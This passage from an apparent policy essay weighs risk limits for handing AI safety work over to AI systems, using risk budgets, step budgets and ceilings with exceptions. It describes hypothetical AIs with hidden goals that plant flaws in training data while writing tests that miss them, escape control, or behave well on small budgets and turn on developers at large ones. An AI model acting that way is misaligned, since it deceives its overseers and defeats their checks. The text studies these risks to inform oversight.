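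*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline frozen before modern AI, for instance at 2023 technology, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes judging each openly released model against the developer's previous one as a "slippery slope". The Frontier Model Forum accepts that a moving baseline can let risk rise gradually, but warns that a frozen one could put careful developers at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

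For a handoff, the regulator has to specify an alternative that the developer could actually choose, rather than only a frozen date. Nobody can return to 2023, so a developer could not learn which of its real options is safer by comparing a handoff with the risks of that year.

*Insuring Every Action* (2026) has the closest model, although it deals with single actions by software agents. Before an agent acts, a program prices the action against a safe default already fixed in a contract, so the agent's operator cannot make the action look better by comparing it with something worse.

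A regulator could define the alternative by either a number or a description. If it fixed the alternative's risk at 15 per cent, the break-even probability of hidden goals would be 6.25 per cent, provided the estimates for the handoff stayed the same. The comparison would then become a fixed limit, as happened when reactor advisers based a limit on deaths from coal. If governments later agreed on a pause with a 5 per cent risk, the rule would still permit the handoff in Case C. The regulator could avoid this by lowering the 15 per cent figure as soon as the alternative becomes less risky, but raising it only after a public review.

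If the regulator instead fixed a description of the alternative, such as "human researchers stay in charge for another six months", outsiders could re-estimate its risk every few months. The limit would then change with events, but the developer could not substitute a more frightening alternative.

### Handing over part of the work

The rules so far treat a handoff as all or nothing. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, describes a range of options between treating an AI as hostile and trusting it with everything. People might trust an AI fully on some tasks while checking it on others, or keep strategic decisions for themselves until later AIs can make them well. He expects partial trust to matter well before a full handoff.

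He does not give it a numerical budget, but others have proposed risk budgets for AI. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) applies one to a car's automatic emergency brake. The regulator and the developer start with a failure rate of one in a billion per hour and divide it among the ways the system can fail, weighting each by how often the conditions for it occur. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes limits on the risk that each component of an AI system contributes.

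A developer could use a similar method to decide how much work to include in a partial handoff. In the three cases, hidden goals raise the risk of a full handoff by 80 percentage points, from 10 to 90 per cent. A 5 per cent limit therefore allows hidden goals to add 5 per cent of 80, or four points. Suppose the 80 points divide among the tasks as follows.

| Work given to the AI | Extra risk if it has hidden goals | Running total |
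|---|---|---|
| Experiments that people can repeat | 5 points | 5 |
| Safety software | 10 points | 15 |
| Conceptual research | 20 points | 35 |
| Training data for the next model | 20 points | 55 |
| Deciding when to trust the next model | 25 points | 80 |

If the AI has a 20 per cent chance of hidden goals, the developer can hand over tasks worth up to 20 points, because a fifth of 20 is four, which is the limit. That covers the experiments and the software. At a 10 per cent chance the developer could add conceptual research, and at 5 per cent it could hand over everything.

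In Case B, handing over only some of the tasks could carry less risk than handing over all or none of them. Suppose people hand over only the first two tasks. The risk is 22 per cent with an honest AI, because people still do the rest slowly, and 37 per cent with one that has hidden goals. If the chance of hidden goals is 20 per cent, the total risk is 25 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the full handoff and 30 per cent for none.

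The division is less tidy than the table suggests, because an AI with hidden goals has them in every task it does, whereas an emergency brake that fails in the rain may still work in the dark. Two tasks can also be more dangerous together than separately. An AI that prepares the next model's training data and writes the software for testing that model could plant a flaw and make sure the tests missed it. The developer therefore has to estimate the risk of all the tasks together, and do so again whenever it adds one.

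The small figure for experiments also depends on people repeating some of them. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), which concerns software development, treats an agent's autonomy as limited by budgets for money, risk and human attention. A developer could stay within its risk budget on paper while its staff had no time left for the repeat experiments that justified the figure.

#### A budget of steps

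A developer could also limit how long an AI works without a check. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) derives the largest number of steps that keeps the chance of losing control within a given tolerance. At each step the agent might escape control, or its run might end in some other way, for instance because a monitor stops it. If *e* is the chance of losing control at each step and *s* is the chance that the run ends at that step for any reason, including loss of control, the chance of losing control within *K* steps is

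(*e* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴷ)

If *e* is 0.1 per cent and *s* is 1 per cent, a developer that tolerates a 1 per cent chance of losing control can allow 10 steps, and one that tolerates 5 per cent can allow 68. A developer that tolerates 10 per cent needs no limit, because nine runs in ten would end in some other way before control was lost.

The calculation assumes that the chances stay the same whatever budget the agent has, and the paper warns that it guarantees nothing if they change. They probably would change for an AI with hidden goals, which might behave perfectly when given 10 steps but act against its developers when given 10,000. Evidence from small budgets would then make the larger budget look safe when it was not.

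### When nobody can meet the ceiling

Suppose the best audits leave a 20 per cent chance of hidden goals, while the risk of the alternative rises from 30 to 60 per cent because a rival is moving faster. A full handoff still carries a 26 per cent risk. The total risk of the partial handoff rises from 25 to, say, 48 per cent, because people still do much of the work and the rival becomes more dangerous.

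| Rule | Alternative at 30% | Alternative at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison alone | Hand off; risk 26% | Hand off; risk 26% |
| Both tests, with a 5% ceiling | Refuse; risk 30% | Refuse; risk 60% |
| Comparison, with a 50% ceiling on hidden goals | Hand off; risk 26% | Hand off; risk 26% |
| Review above 5% | The reviewers decide | The reviewers decide, with less time |
| Alternative fixed at 15% | Refuse; risk 30% | Refuse, unless the regulator revises the figure; risk 60% |
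| Partial handoff within the budget | Hand over two tasks; risk 25% | Hand over two tasks; risk 48% |

For a developer who reports 60 per cent, the 5 per cent ceiling adds 34 points of risk if the estimates are right. The possibility that developers exaggerate is also a weaker argument for the ceiling here. If the true figure for those who exaggerate is still 15 per cent, refusing everyone who reports 60 is the safer policy only if more than about three-quarters of them are exaggerating. The partial handoff becomes a worse compromise over time, and Greenblatt expects human work to become uncompetitive quickly once capable AIs are available.

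A fixed ceiling has no effect if the developer drops it whenever the alternative is worse than the handoff. When the alternative is safer, the comparison already forbids the handoff, so the ceiling can change the decision only when the alternative is worse. Since the developer drops the ceiling in those cases, its rule is just a comparative limit.

A limit can still constrain a company if its exceptions are narrow, but not if they apply in ordinary circumstances. As Williams and colleagues point out, Anthropic's 2023 pledge had a narrow exception. The company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it, but only in consultation with governments. An ordinary race with competitors would not have qualified. The company later adopted a looser exception that applied when rivals were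 careless, and eventually dropped the pledge.

An exception for careless rivals is especially hard to apply to hidden goals. Williams and colleagues say a company would have to work out what a rival's model can do, how good the rival's safeguards are, and whether weakening its own would raise the total risk. For a handoff, it would have to judge whether the rival's AI was scheming, when it cannot be sure about its own. Williams and colleagues also say that dangers from loss of control can add up. A terrorist who already has one dangerous model may gain little from another, but if two AIs each have a 1 per cent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2 per cent. If every developer has such an exception, one careless company can release all the others from their limits.

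Another purely logical possibility is to let the developer exceed the ceiling only if the handoff would at least halve the risk. With a 20 per cent chance of hidden goals, the developer could hand off only if the alternative carried a risk of at least 52 per cent. Because the alternative's risk cannot exceed 100 per cent, the exception could never permit a handoff with a risk above 50 per cent, such as one to a known schemer that carried a 90 per cent risk. The rule would also protect against estimates of the alternative's risk that were up to twice the true figure, but outsiders would still have to check that nobody had exaggerated by more.

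The drawback is that if the alternative's risk is 50 per cent, the developer refuses and accepts 24 extra percentage points of risk, or 1.9 billion expected deaths if the catastrophe kills everyone. A developer should not promise this now if it would not accept it at the time. It would be more honest to adopt a comparative limit openly and work on getting somebody else to estimate the alternative's risk.

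A ceiling is easier to keep if it applies before the developer trains the AI, because the developer then has no finished system it might be tempted to use. Greenblatt thinks it is risky to train an AI that people cannot control, even if the developer plans to hand off only when it detects no scheming, because the developer might irrationally use a known schemer anyway. He writes that in an ideal world developers would need something like a safety case before increasing capabilities further, though he thinks this is unlikely. But before training, the developer also has less evidence, because it cannot audit an AI that does not exist yet and would have to estimate the risk of hidden goals from earlier models.
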